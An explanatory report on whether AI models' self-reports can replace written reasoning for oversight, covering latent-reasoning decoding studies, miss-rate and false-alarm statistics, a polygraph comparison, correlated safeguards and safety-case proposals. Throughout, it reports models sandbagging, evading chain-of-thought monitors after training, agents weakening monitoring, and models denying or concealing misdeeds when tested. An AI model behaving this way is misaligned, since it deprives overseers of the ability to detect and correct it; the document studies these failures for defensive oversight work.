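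Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and a version of Llama (about a billion) to reason silently in six steps per question, using Coconut and a similar design called CODI. In one maths problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and completes 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected working is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. For each silent step, the researchers listed the ten words or numbers it most resembled. They then searched backwards from the answer for the numbers in the expected working, and also accepted numbers given in the question.

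In the GPT-2 models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered the complete expected working for 71% to 93% of correct answers, but only 24% to 36% of wrong ones. When the Llama models are included, the lowest rate for correct answers is 65%. They found working from unrelated problems at most 8% of the time, so the matches weren't chance. However, the question supplied much of the working. When they stopped accepting numbers from the question, the rate for correct answers fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models. The silent steps of those three models mostly contained intermediate results, not the numbers that produced them.

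A low rate for wrong answers is partly to be expected, since a model that went wrong may not have followed the expected steps. The bigger problem for oversight is that the search requires knowing the correct steps in advance, and a monitor looking for a hidden plan doesn't know them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore built a second method, which resembles a prediction test. It proposes a step, such as 10 × 3 = 30, changes the 10 in the question, and checks whether the decoded 30 changes to match. It makes three such changes for each step. When all three had to succeed, the method recovered working for 67% of correct answers from the GPT-2 version of Coconut. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Coconut's results fell by up to 49 points between the GPT-2 and Llama versions, while CODI's changed by 8 points or less. Since both models are very small and Coconut's results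 still fell that much, the method may not work on a large model.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) directly compares written and silent reasoning. The researchers gave the same billion-parameter Llama maths problems and everyday-knowledge questions, sometimes adding a hint in which the user suggested an answer. The hint was always correct, so a monitor couldn't tell from a right answer alone whether the model had copied it. The monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the answer. The researchers knew whether it had because they also ran each question without the hint, as in OpenAI's intervention tests.

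Some of the original models made little use of the hints, so Ferreira and colleagues trained them to rely on hints more. They tested a version that answered immediately, one that reasoned in writing and two that reasoned silently. One silent version used CODI and the other used SIM-CoT, which also trains each silent step to match a written one.

In maths, a monitor could do well by reading the written reasoning, because a model that copied the hint often gave an answer that contradicted its working. The answer disagreed with the last line of the working in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in 4% of the others. When the hint changed the answer to an everyday question, such disagreement was less common (26%, against 7% in the other cases), because a model can write plausible support for almost any answer.

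Converting silent steps into text helped monitors on maths problems but not on everyday questions, where SIM-CoT's decoder turned every silent step into a phrase beginning with "People". A probe on the answer itself worked best for most tasks and kinds of reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that how well a model can be monitored depends more on the task and on access to the network's internals than on whether the reasoning is written or silent.

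The probe's scores on datasets it wasn't trained on, shown in the table, qualify that conclusion. Each score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen hint-driven answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer that wasn't hint-driven, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| How the model reasons | New maths problems | New everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.90 | 0.88 |
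| In writing | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Silently (CODI) | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Silently (SIM-CoT) | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The kind of reasoning mattered little in maths but a lot on everyday questions. On the everyday questions, the two silent models lost the most when the questions changed, and the probe was close to chance on SIM-CoT. The probe also did well on the model that didn't reason, which suggests that it was detecting a copied answer rather than following a chain of thought. Detecting a long plan to sabotage a project would be a different task.

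Neither study provides much evidence about frontier models. The maths problems take at most eight steps, while a coding agent may work for hours on a task with no standard solution. The models had also learned from readable worked solutions, which gave them a human pattern to copy in their silent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that their methods may not work on models that learn latent reasoning during initial training, and neither study included a looped model. Some of the silent steps may not matter, since Cui and colleagues found that CODI on the same Llama model still got around 30% of maths problems right with no silent steps.

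The studies show that silent reasoning can sometimes be read, and they give developers methods to try. But they don't provide a miss rate that developers could apply to a frontier model.

### From the test to real use

All these forms of validation measure how reliable reports are in a test, and that reliability may not hold in real use, where the flaws, the tasks and the model's reasons for hiding something may all be different.

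Planted flaws may be easier to report than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the training they used to plant habits may have changed only a small, readable part of each network, while a natural flaw could be more spread out. Shenoy and colleagues planted two habits at different times, one of which was supplying expected test answers. When a habit was new to the model, 22% to 26% of reports mentioned it. When it was already in the base model on which they trained the adapter, only 8% to 10% did. A natural flaw is more like the second case, because it is already there before the developer trains the model to report.

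Reports may also get worse on unfamiliar tasks. In one version of Zhao and colleagues' image model, the average agreement between translated steps and final answers was 0.45 on questions similar to its training data, but 0.21 on a separate set of maths questions with pictures. The maths questions may have been harder, but the work a developer gives its model after the tests may also be harder.

A model may also recognise a test. OpenAI warned in March that evaluations could overestimate how safe agents are if the agents can reshape their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it. Self-reports could mislead in the same way, since a model could be candid only when it suspects a test. The developer of a latent-reasoning model would also lose the written signs of suspicion that Apollo Research found in Astra's reasoning.

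Finally, a model with a reason to conceal something may report differently from one without. The AuditBench models deny their habits because they were trained to, and they may do so whatever the circumstances. A model pursuing a goal of its own could answer honestly about small faults and lie about a serious one. OpenAI found that instructions to evade monitoring could lower Astra's measured monitorability. A good result from a cooperative model therefore doesn't show how the same model would report if it had something to conceal.

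A validation set that answered these objections would need several features:

- It should include flaws from several sources, some planted early in training and some late, by different methods. It should also include natural flaws that investigators have already traced, such as those of the OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring. The developer should publish a miss rate for each group and plan around the worst, because it can't know which group the next flaw will resemble.
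- It needs many models and actions with nothing to disclose, so that the developer can measure false alarms. Kutsyk and Zieliński included one such model, which is too few to give a rate.
- The cases should look like real work. OpenAI has suitable material, since it checked Astra's behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Before using such cases, a developer should check whether a model can pick out the planted ones.
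- Some of the models should have a reason to conceal what they did, and the developer should compare their reports with those of the same models without that reason. If the miss rate rises sharply, the reports are least reliable when the developer most needs them.
- The questions should cover particular actions as well as general habits, and ask for forecasts that the developer can check.
- The tested model should have the same design and size as the one the developer plans to use. The graders should see only what a monitor would see in use, and nobody should have used the cases to train the reports.

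Even this set would leave out the best-hidden flaws, because a natural flaw can enter it only after someone has discovered it. The miss rate in use could therefore be higher than the measured one. Adding more cases of the same kinds would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct this bias.

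## How low must the failure rate be, and how many tests would show it?

The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the model misbehaves and how many undetected misdeeds people would accept. Suppose a developer's coding agents complete 10 million tasks in a year, and 1,000 of them involve a serious misdeed that the code alone wouldn't reveal. These figures are invented because nobody knows the true ones. If self-reports are the only safeguard, a miss rate of 10% leaves 100 misdeeds undetected, 1% leaves 10, and 0.1% leaves one. A developer that could accept only one undetected misdeed a year would therefore need a miss rate of 0.1%, or 0.01% if its agents did ten times as much work.

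If the target failure rate is ten times lower, showing that the model's reports meet it takes about ten times as many tests.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Experimenters can measure a miss rate only from cases in which they know the model misbehaved. Suppose the model's reports disclose the misdeed in all of 100 such cases. The miss rate might be zero, but it might also be 1%, since a model with that rate would have a 37% chance of disclosing all 100 misdeeds (0.99 to the 100th power). A miss rate of 10% is much harder to believe, because the chance would then be about one in 38,000.

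By convention, statisticians reject any miss rate that would have given the clean result less than a 5% chance. If the miss rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still believable, known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 clean cases, the bound is 2.95%. For a large number of clean cases, n, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the miss rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean cases (2,995 by the exact formula), and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

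*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to published safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can show at best that a model complies with fewer than 0.57% of such requests. Kaur examined eight test suites and concluded that they are large enough to test for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

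The 5% is a choice, and relaxing it would make a developer's task easier. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying automated control systems, calculates that 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The same claim takes 59 episodes at 95% confidence and 90 at 99%.

The 95% is also easy to misread as the probability that the miss rate is below the bound. To get that probability, an assessor has to start with a belief about the miss rate and update it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for an assessor who starts out knowing nothing. After t hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another s hours is t/(t + s), so the chance of lasting another t hours is only 50%. If we count cases instead of hours, 3,000 clean cases give a 75% chance that the model will disclose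 all of the next 1,000 misdeeds. In the example, that leaves a one-in-four chance of at least one undetected misdeed in the first year.

### What one miss does

Suppose one of the 3,000 reports fails to disclose the misdeed. The bound is now the failure rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing at most one miss. That rate is about 4.74/n, or roughly one in 630 for 3,000 reports, so the tests no longer support the claim of one in 1,000.

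| Misses seen | Upper bound after 3,000 cases | Total cases needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | about 10,500 |
| 10 | 0.57% | about 17,000 |

The developer has to choose one of these totals before testing starts. If it planned 3,000 cases, saw a miss and then kept adding cases until the bound was low enough, it would give itself several chances to pass, and the true confidence would be lower than 95%.

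Adjusting the model and starting again has the same problem. Suppose the true miss rate is one in 1,000 and the adjustments don't lower it. Each new run of 2,995 cases still has a 5% chance of being clean, and after 14 attempts there is a 51% chance that at least one was. A developer should therefore publish its failed attempts along with the clean run. An adjustment can also make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair to software may introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't.

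*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next episode will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The bound stays valid however often the developer looks at the results. The classic Good–Turing method estimates this chance by dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of episodes. If ten kinds have each appeared once in 5,000 episodes, the chance is roughly 10 in 5,000. On real records of coding agents, the new bound was tighter than simple Good–Turing bounds. But the new method needs a dependable way to recognise a failure in at least some of the episodes, which the developer may not have when the failure is a hidden intention.

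### When misdeeds are rare

The false-alarm rate matters as much as the miss rate when nearly all episodes are innocent. Suppose the reports miss 10% of the 1,000 misdeeds and contain false admissions of misconduct in 1% of innocent episodes.

| | Report admits a misdeed | Report admits nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdeed | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |

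Fewer than one admission in 100 points to a real misdeed. If a person spent ten minutes on each admission, checking them all would take nearly 17,000 hours, about a year's work for nine people. The 100 missed misdeeds would be among the 9.9 million reports that admit nothing.

The same reports would look excellent in a typical validation test. If half of 2,000 test cases contained misdeeds, the model would make 900 true admissions and 10 false ones, so 99% of its admissions would be right. The model's error rates are the same in both settings, but the base rate, the share of episodes that contain a misdeed, is one in two in the test and one in 10,000 in use. A developer that publishes only the share of admissions that were correct in testing therefore gives very little information about how the reports will perform in use.

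The developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009% to bring false alarms down to one for each misdeed caught. Showing a rate that low takes about 33,000 innocent cases without a false alarm. These cases are relatively easy to collect because agents produce them all the time, but someone has to be sure that they are innocent.

### The polygraph precedent

The US Department of Energy faced this problem when it used polygraph tests to look for spies among its laboratory staff. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people that includes 10 spies, and assumes a more accurate test than the evidence supported. On a sensitive setting, the test would catch 8 spies and wrongly accuse 1,598 loyal employees. On a stricter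 setting, it would wrongly accuse only 39 and be right about more than 99.5% of employees, but it would catch just 2 of the spies. The Council found this choice unacceptable and advised against relying on the polygraph for screening.

The same polygraph would work well on criminal suspects. If half of the suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed the test would be guilty, depending on the setting. The Council found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms per spy caught far more than the test's accuracy did. A coding agent questioned about a suspicious edit is like a criminal suspect, but questioning every agent after every task is like screening a workforce.

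Screening questions also have to be vague. An employee asked about a particular file knows the truthful answer, but one asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not be sure what counts. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 likewise raised false alarms only when the question was vague.

All 57 studies that the Council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes with little at stake. The Council concluded that accuracy in real use was almost certainly lower. Tests with planted flaws may also overstate accuracy for the same reason.

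The Council also worried about people who passed. Officials in several agencies believed that passing "cleared" an employee of suspicion, which could lead them to relax other precautions. In the coding example, the chance that an episode contains a misdeed is one in 10,000 before anyone reads the report, and about one in 99,000 if the model reports no misdeed. A clean report lowers the estimate about tenfold, but most of the reassurance comes from misdeeds already being rare.

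Doctors can use an imperfect screening test because they can follow it with a more accurate one. The Department of Energy had no such follow-up for its polygraph screening. A developer can check a model's reports about its actions against the code and the logs. For reports about its intentions, the natural follow-up is to read the written reasoning, so a developer that gives up written reasoning moves closer to the department's position.

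The department later narrowed its testing from an estimate of more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the later research and found that the Council's conclusions still stood, although supporters of the polygraph still claim an accuracy of 90% or better. The polygraph's accuracy figures don't carry over to AI models, because developers can train a model to report honestly and test it on thousands of cases where they know the truth. The arithmetic of rare events still applies, and better training helps only by lowering the two error rates.

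### Showing that reports are no worse

A developer might claim that self-reports catch as many misdeeds as a monitor reading the written reasoning, rather than claim a particular miss rate. Failing to find a difference between the two methods wouldn't be enough to show this. If each method caught 45 of 50 misdeeds, the true catch rate of self-reports could still be about 12 percentage points lower, because chance can hide a difference of that size in such a small sample.

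Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a new drug against an established one. They first choose a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would tolerate, and then try to show that the new drug is not worse by more than that. They call this a non-inferiority trial. Suppose both methods really catch 90% of misdeeds, and the developer chooses a margin of 5 percentage points. It must also choose two risks of error:

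- The risk of approving reports that really are 5 points worse. The usual choice is 2.5%, which corresponds to 1.960 standard deviations.
- The risk of rejecting reports that really are just as good. A choice of 10%, or 90% power, corresponds to 1.282 standard deviations.

The number of cases needed for each method is then:

n = (1.960 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.05² ≈ 757

The middle term measures how much the two catch rates vary by chance. With 757 cases for each method, the reports would pass if their catch rate was no more than about 2 percentage points below the monitor's. The remaining 3 points of the margin allow for chance.

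Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. The table also shows what each margin would permit in the example with 1,000 misdeeds a year, of which a monitor reading the written reasoning would miss 100.

| Margin | Cases for each method | Misdeeds the reports could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | up to 200 |
| 5 points | 757 | up to 150 |
| 2 points | 4,729 | up to 120 |
| 1 point | 18,914 | up to 110 |

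A 5-point margin would allow up to 50% more misdeeds to go undetected in return for a cheaper or more capable model. Statistics can't determine whether that is a good exchange, because it depends on how much harm the extra 50 undetected misdeeds would do and who would suffer it. The developer gets most of the savings, while other people may bear much of the harm. The developer should at least choose the margin before seeing the results and state it as a number of missed misdeeds. If the written reasoning revealed 99% of misdeeds, the same 5 points would allow the reports to miss up to six times as many as the reasoning does.

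The comparison also needs a separate margin for false alarms. Littlewood and Strigini say that requiring a new computer not to increase risk is often ambiguous. Their example is an alarm system, whose effect on safety depends on its missed alarms, its false alarms and how its operators respond. They conclude that replacing one alarm with another is easy to assess only if the new one behaves almost exactly like the old one. Self-reports and written reasoning tend to fail on different cases, so their failure totals could be equal even if self-reports do worse on the cases that matter most.

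Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, also requires that the established treatment's benefit be large, precisely known and relevant to the setting of the new trial. Here the established treatment is written reasoning, so testers would need to measure how much it reveals on the kind of work the new model will do, because showing that the model's own reports match an uninformative baseline would prove little.

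### Why the real evidence is weaker

These formulas assume that each test is a separate random draw from the situations the model will meet in use, but real tests usually aren't. Suppose a developer builds its 3,000 cases from 30 scenarios, each in 100 versions with different names and numbers. If the model's reports either succeed on every version of a scenario or fail on every version, the developer effectively has only 30 cases, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

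Partial similarity between versions of a scenario also weakens the evidence a lot. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 versions and ρ at only 0.1, the 3,000 cases are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.1%. The developer can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because every outcome was the same. It would need evidence from earlier models whose reports sometimes failed.

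The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose reports miss 0.1% of simple cheats and 20% of sabotage spread over a long project. If 99% of the test cases are simple cheats, the overall miss rate is 0.3%. If half of the misdeeds in real use are sabotage, the rate there is 10%. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that engineers had no method for converting it to another. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical certificates for AI agents depend on assumptions that audits don't test, and that the certified result can change substantially if the assumptions do.

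The most serious problem is a model that chooses when to conceal its misdeeds. If it lied only when it had a chance to disable the company's monitoring, which ordinary tests wouldn't offer, it would pass whether the developer ran 3,000 tests or 3 million. It might even meet a target of one concealed misdeed in 1,000, but the one it concealed would be the most dangerous of them.

Kaur adds that if a model works out that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy, all the results depend on that one decision, which limits what further tests can reveal. Polygraph tests of people had a similar problem. The National Research Council noted that people can deliberately alter the responses a polygraph measures, and that those who pose the major security threats have the strongest incentive to learn how.

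### The limits that engineers found in 1993

Engineers reached similar conclusions about conventional software long before large language models. Rules for civil aircraft called for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

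Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because testing finds the common faults first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Each further improvement took proportionally more testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

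A good record with earlier models doesn't help much either. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor started out knowing nothing, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last ten models all reported reliably could give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of doing the same. That estimate assumes the eleventh was built in much the same way, so a move to latent reasoning would weaken it.

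Computers have become much faster and tests much cheaper, so more testing is now practical. Butler and Finelli accepted that a system might be an exception if it rarely acts but engineers can test it quickly. If it handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Developers can also run many copies of an AI agent in parallel. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that simulation had made very long tests feasible, but argued that the main doubt is then about the simulator and whatever decides if an output is correct. If there is a 2% chance that the grader can't recognise a concealed misdeed, clean results from that grader can't by themselves make the developer more than 98% confident, however many tests it marks.

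They also corrected a common misreading of their earlier paper, which had not set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. That limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect. A miss rate of one in 1,000 is far less demanding than the aircraft requirement, and a large developer could collect the few thousand good cases needed to test it. But if agents eventually do work in which a single concealed misdeed could be catastrophic, the required miss rate could be far too low for testing to establish.

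Proof can reduce the amount of testing. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about 3 billion runs without a failure, but a developer that can prove a program correct on some of its inputs only has to test the rest. If the proof covered 99% of uses, about 30 million failure-free tests of the remaining 1% would be enough. This works for ordinary programs with a precise specification, but nobody can yet define an honest report precisely enough to prove that a large model will always give one.

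Forecasting can extract more information from each test than counting failures does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a bad behaviour, even if that probability was tiny. The highest probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Forecasting would probably not help with a model that conceals information only in a situation unlike any in the tests, because the tests would contain no early signs to extrapolate from.

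Kaur recommends making tests more discriminating. Suppose a skilled team could get 90% of unsafe models to reveal the problem and would wrongly report a problem in only 10% of safe models. If that team tested a model once and found no problem, the result would be as informative as about 4,400 clean results from an ordinary test for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests in an unsafe model and half as often in a safe one. These rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the real ones on models with known flaws. But for rare and deliberate concealment, a few hard tests are likely to be more informative than a very large number of easy ones.

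Regulators can also avoid asking for more than tests can show. Littlewood and Strigini report that, under the UK nuclear industry's guidelines, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its makers claimed. A plant that needed to be safer than that had to have separate safeguards.

### Two safeguards that miss the same cases

A second safeguard lets a developer accept a higher miss rate from a model's self-reports. Suppose the reports miss 10% of misdeeds, and an automated monitor that reads the agent's actions misses 5%. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both miss 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of misdeeds, or 5 in 1,000. But if every misdeed that gets past the monitor also gets past the reports, both miss 5%, or 50 in 1,000, and the reports add nothing to the monitor.

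Safeguards can fail together even if neither influences the other, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose all the misses occur in the hardest fifth of cases, where the reports miss half of the misdeeds and the monitor misses a quarter. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 5%. Within the hardest fifth, both safeguards miss the same misdeed 0.50 × 0.25 = 12.5% of the time. That is 2.5% of all misdeeds, five times the 0.5% expected if their misses were independent across all cases.

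In the best-known experiment on this problem, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using several versions makes a system more reliable. The gain is smaller than you would expect from multiplying the versions' failure rates.

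AI models share errors too. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of the same model observe a teammate and counted how often all three were wrong about it. For Claude models, this happened 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as it would if their errors were independent, and for GPT-5.4-mini 3.5 times as often. Mixing different models removed some of the excess but not the part that came from hard cases.

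The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. A developer that uses one of its own models to check another's reports should therefore expect both models to miss some of the same errors. Concealment also links failures, because a model hiding a misdeed can make its actions look innocent and then give a report that matches.

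A developer can't assume that two safeguards fail independently, and proving it is as hard as the original problem. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours but fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. It is safer to measure how often both safeguards miss the same case. Showing that this happens in fewer than one case in 1,000 again takes 3,000 cases with no joint miss.

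A very simple second safeguard is a partial exception. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes systems that pair a complex component with one so simple that it may have no faults at all. Hard cases can't make a faultless component fail, so an assessor can work out how confident to be in the system by multiplying the complex component's miss rate by the probability that the simple one has a fault.

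For a coding agent, the simple component could be a block on reading the answers a test expects. If self-reports miss 10% of attempts to copy those answers, and an assessor is 99% sure that the block is faultless, the chance that an attempt gets past both is at most 0.10 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. This figure covers only that kind of cheating. For misbehavior that no simple rule can block, the developer still has to measure how often its safeguards fail together.

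## What should a developer have to show before giving up written reasoning?

No published proposal sets out what a model's self-reports would have to achieve before they could replace its written reasoning. The two closest proposals address related questions. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) covers what companies should disclose about designs that could make reasoning harder to read. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, explains how written reasoning can support an argument that a model is safe. Anyone who wants requirements for self-reports has to infer them from these proposals and from the evidence on how self-reports fail.

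### Disclosing the design

Redwood published its proposal a week after OpenAI released Astra. It covers designs that let a model reason much further between words or let several agents exchange internal numbers instead of text. It asks companies to do three things.

The first is to report regularly how much silent reasoning their designs allow, and to have outsiders verify the figures. Redwood suggests measuring this by opaque serial depth, stated as a multiple of an openly released model's depth calculated by the same method. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 gave outsiders no such reference point. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that are never released, because a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage. The outsiders could check the figures without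 seeing the architecture by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to tell them if the figures were false.

Companies could also measure how much a new design improves the model's ability without written reasoning, compared with its overall ability. If its ability without written reasoning rose much faster than in the past, the design would probably be moving reasoning out of the text.

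The second request is that companies share what they know about how monitorability varies with design and training. They would do this roughly every six months and whenever a new design greatly increases depth. Ideally they would include stress tests, in which experimenters try to get a model to reason without a monitor noticing. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets.

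Third, each company would publish a policy on which designs it regards as suspect, what test results would show that such a design does not reduce monitorability, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood also wants companies to indicate how much they are investing in suspect designs, for example by giving a rough share of research computing and a number of researchers.

The policy would require a company to name the evidence before it had the results, a burden of proof that Korbak and colleagues did not ask for in 2025. But the company would write its own standard and could set it low. A model designed to write no reasoning could also hardly pass a test of whether people can still read its reasoning. A company that wanted such a model would have to defend the lost readability as a trade-off for performance, and Redwood sets no limit on these trade-offs. The proposal doesn't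 mention self-reports, but it could naturally be extended to require the policy to state which self-report results would count, on which tests, and how much lost readability they could make up for.

Publishing a single ratio gives away very little, though companies may object that such disclosures help competitors. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued during the Astra dispute that publicising technical methods spreads frontier capabilities, so any disclosure should serve an extraordinary public interest. That is a good reason to keep the details of a design private.

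The measure has faults. Sheffield and colleagues calculate a high depth for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which they attribute to a flaw in their definition, since the model does many small computations in sequence that use very little compute. Depth also does not detect when models that already loop deeply switch from writing to each other in English to exchanging internal numbers. It is still useful as an early warning before training begins.

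Depth does not show whether a replacement for written reasoning works, and most other proposed disclosures apply only when there is written reasoning to examine. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* starts its list of indicators with access for qualified outsiders to a model's raw reasoning and to details of its architecture. The other indicators all measure the written reasoning or how much it helps a monitor. A developer that gave up written reasoning could not report these measurements, so it would need equivalent ones for its model's self-reports.

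### The argument that written reasoning supports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Schulz's has two premises. Applied to the danger that a model copies itself out of its developer's servers, they are:

1. The model can't do this without written reasoning.
2. If the model uses written reasoning to work out how to do it, a monitor will notice.

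The written reasoning doesn't have to faithfully record everything the model computed. It can include irrelevant reasoning and leave out reasoning about harmless things, provided the model can't plan an escape without the monitor detecting it. The developer has to repeat the argument for each serious danger, and needs a different argument for any harm that takes little reasoning.

To test the first premise, a developer gives the model dangerous tasks and doesn't let it write out any reasoning. Schulz warns that this test can err in both directions. The model may look too capable because it used its answer as scratch paper. It may look too weak because the developer didn't give it room for silent computation, or because it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Sandbagging is now a practical problem. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when told to, so a low score from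 such a model is weak evidence that it can't do the task.

To test the second premise, experimenters help the model hide its reasoning and see whether it succeeds. Schulz describes tests in which Emmons and colleagues gave models increasing help, from an explanation of the monitoring to training against the monitor. With enough training, the models evaded the monitor completely. Schulz concludes that if any prompt lets a model evade its monitor, a developer planning wide deployment must assume that the model can evade it.

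The evidence from Astra supports this premise better than the first. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a blog post, quotes results from a test in which OpenAI told Astra to solve an extra maths problem without alerting its monitor. Astra solved such problems, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions, and knew to look for irrelevant maths, always noticed. The post objects that a real plan might need writing only for its innocent parts, just as a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read can still use it for train times. The premise therefore holds only if the model has to write down something incriminating.

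A looped model can still fit this safety case. Schulz allows silent reasoning as long as the tests of the first premise include it, so the developer would run those tests with as many loops as the model will ever use. Each added loop makes the premise harder to satisfy.

If a model reasons entirely in silence, the first premise has to cover everything the model can do. A developer that could show that the full model was incapable of serious harm wouldn't need to monitor its reasoning. The second premise has no text to apply to, though Schulz suggests that a separate system might translate the silent states into text. A developer relying on self-reports would instead need the premise that if the model silently works towards serious harm, it will say so when asked, and soon enough for someone to stop it.

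This new premise is much harder to test. Hiding a long plan inside readable reasoning takes skill, so experimenters can push a model to its limit to see whether it can do it. Lying in a self-report takes almost no skill, because any model that can describe its plan can also say it had none, and the AuditBench models learned to deny their planted habits. If a developer applied Schulz's rule about prompts to self-reports, nearly every model would fail. The safety case would have to rest on the model's willingness to tell the truth, which experimenters can observe only in the situations they think to create.

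Schulz discusses a related argument, the deference safety case, in which people accept one AI system's claim that another is safe. This requires separate evidence that the first system is competent and trustworthy. With self-reports, both systems are the same model. Relying on them isn't entirely circular, because it might be easier to show that a model reports honestly than that it always behaves well. OpenAI's confession training relies on that assumption. But the model's good behaviour elsewhere wouldn't be enough to show that its reports are honest.

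The new premise also assumes that someone can use the report. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show why that assumption needs its own test. In one study of models reasoning about security flaws, they found evidence that the models represented relevant information internally and that this information influenced their behaviour. Yet a monitor that had the correct answer did no better than one that always gave the most common verdict. In another study, a monitor could tell when a hint had changed a model's answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism. Similarly, a report could be accurate but useless to a monitor, or useful without describing the mechanism.

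The table separates the requirements that others have published from those inferred here from the safety case and the test results.

| What the developer would have to show | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|
| How much silent reasoning its leading models can do, with outside verification | Redwood Research |
| Which results would clear a suspect design, stated before testing | Redwood Research; applying this to self-reports is an inference |
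| Which serious harms the model can't do without writing, with all its silent computation available | Schulz |
| That the model can describe a harmful plan it formed silently | Inferred from the new premise |
| That it does so when it has a reason to lie | Inferred from the new premise and from tests of concealment |
| That the report arrives before the harmful action takes effect | Inferred from the new premise |
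| That a monitor with only the report and the actions can recognise the danger | Inferred; Li and colleagues propose separate evidence of this kind for written reasoning |
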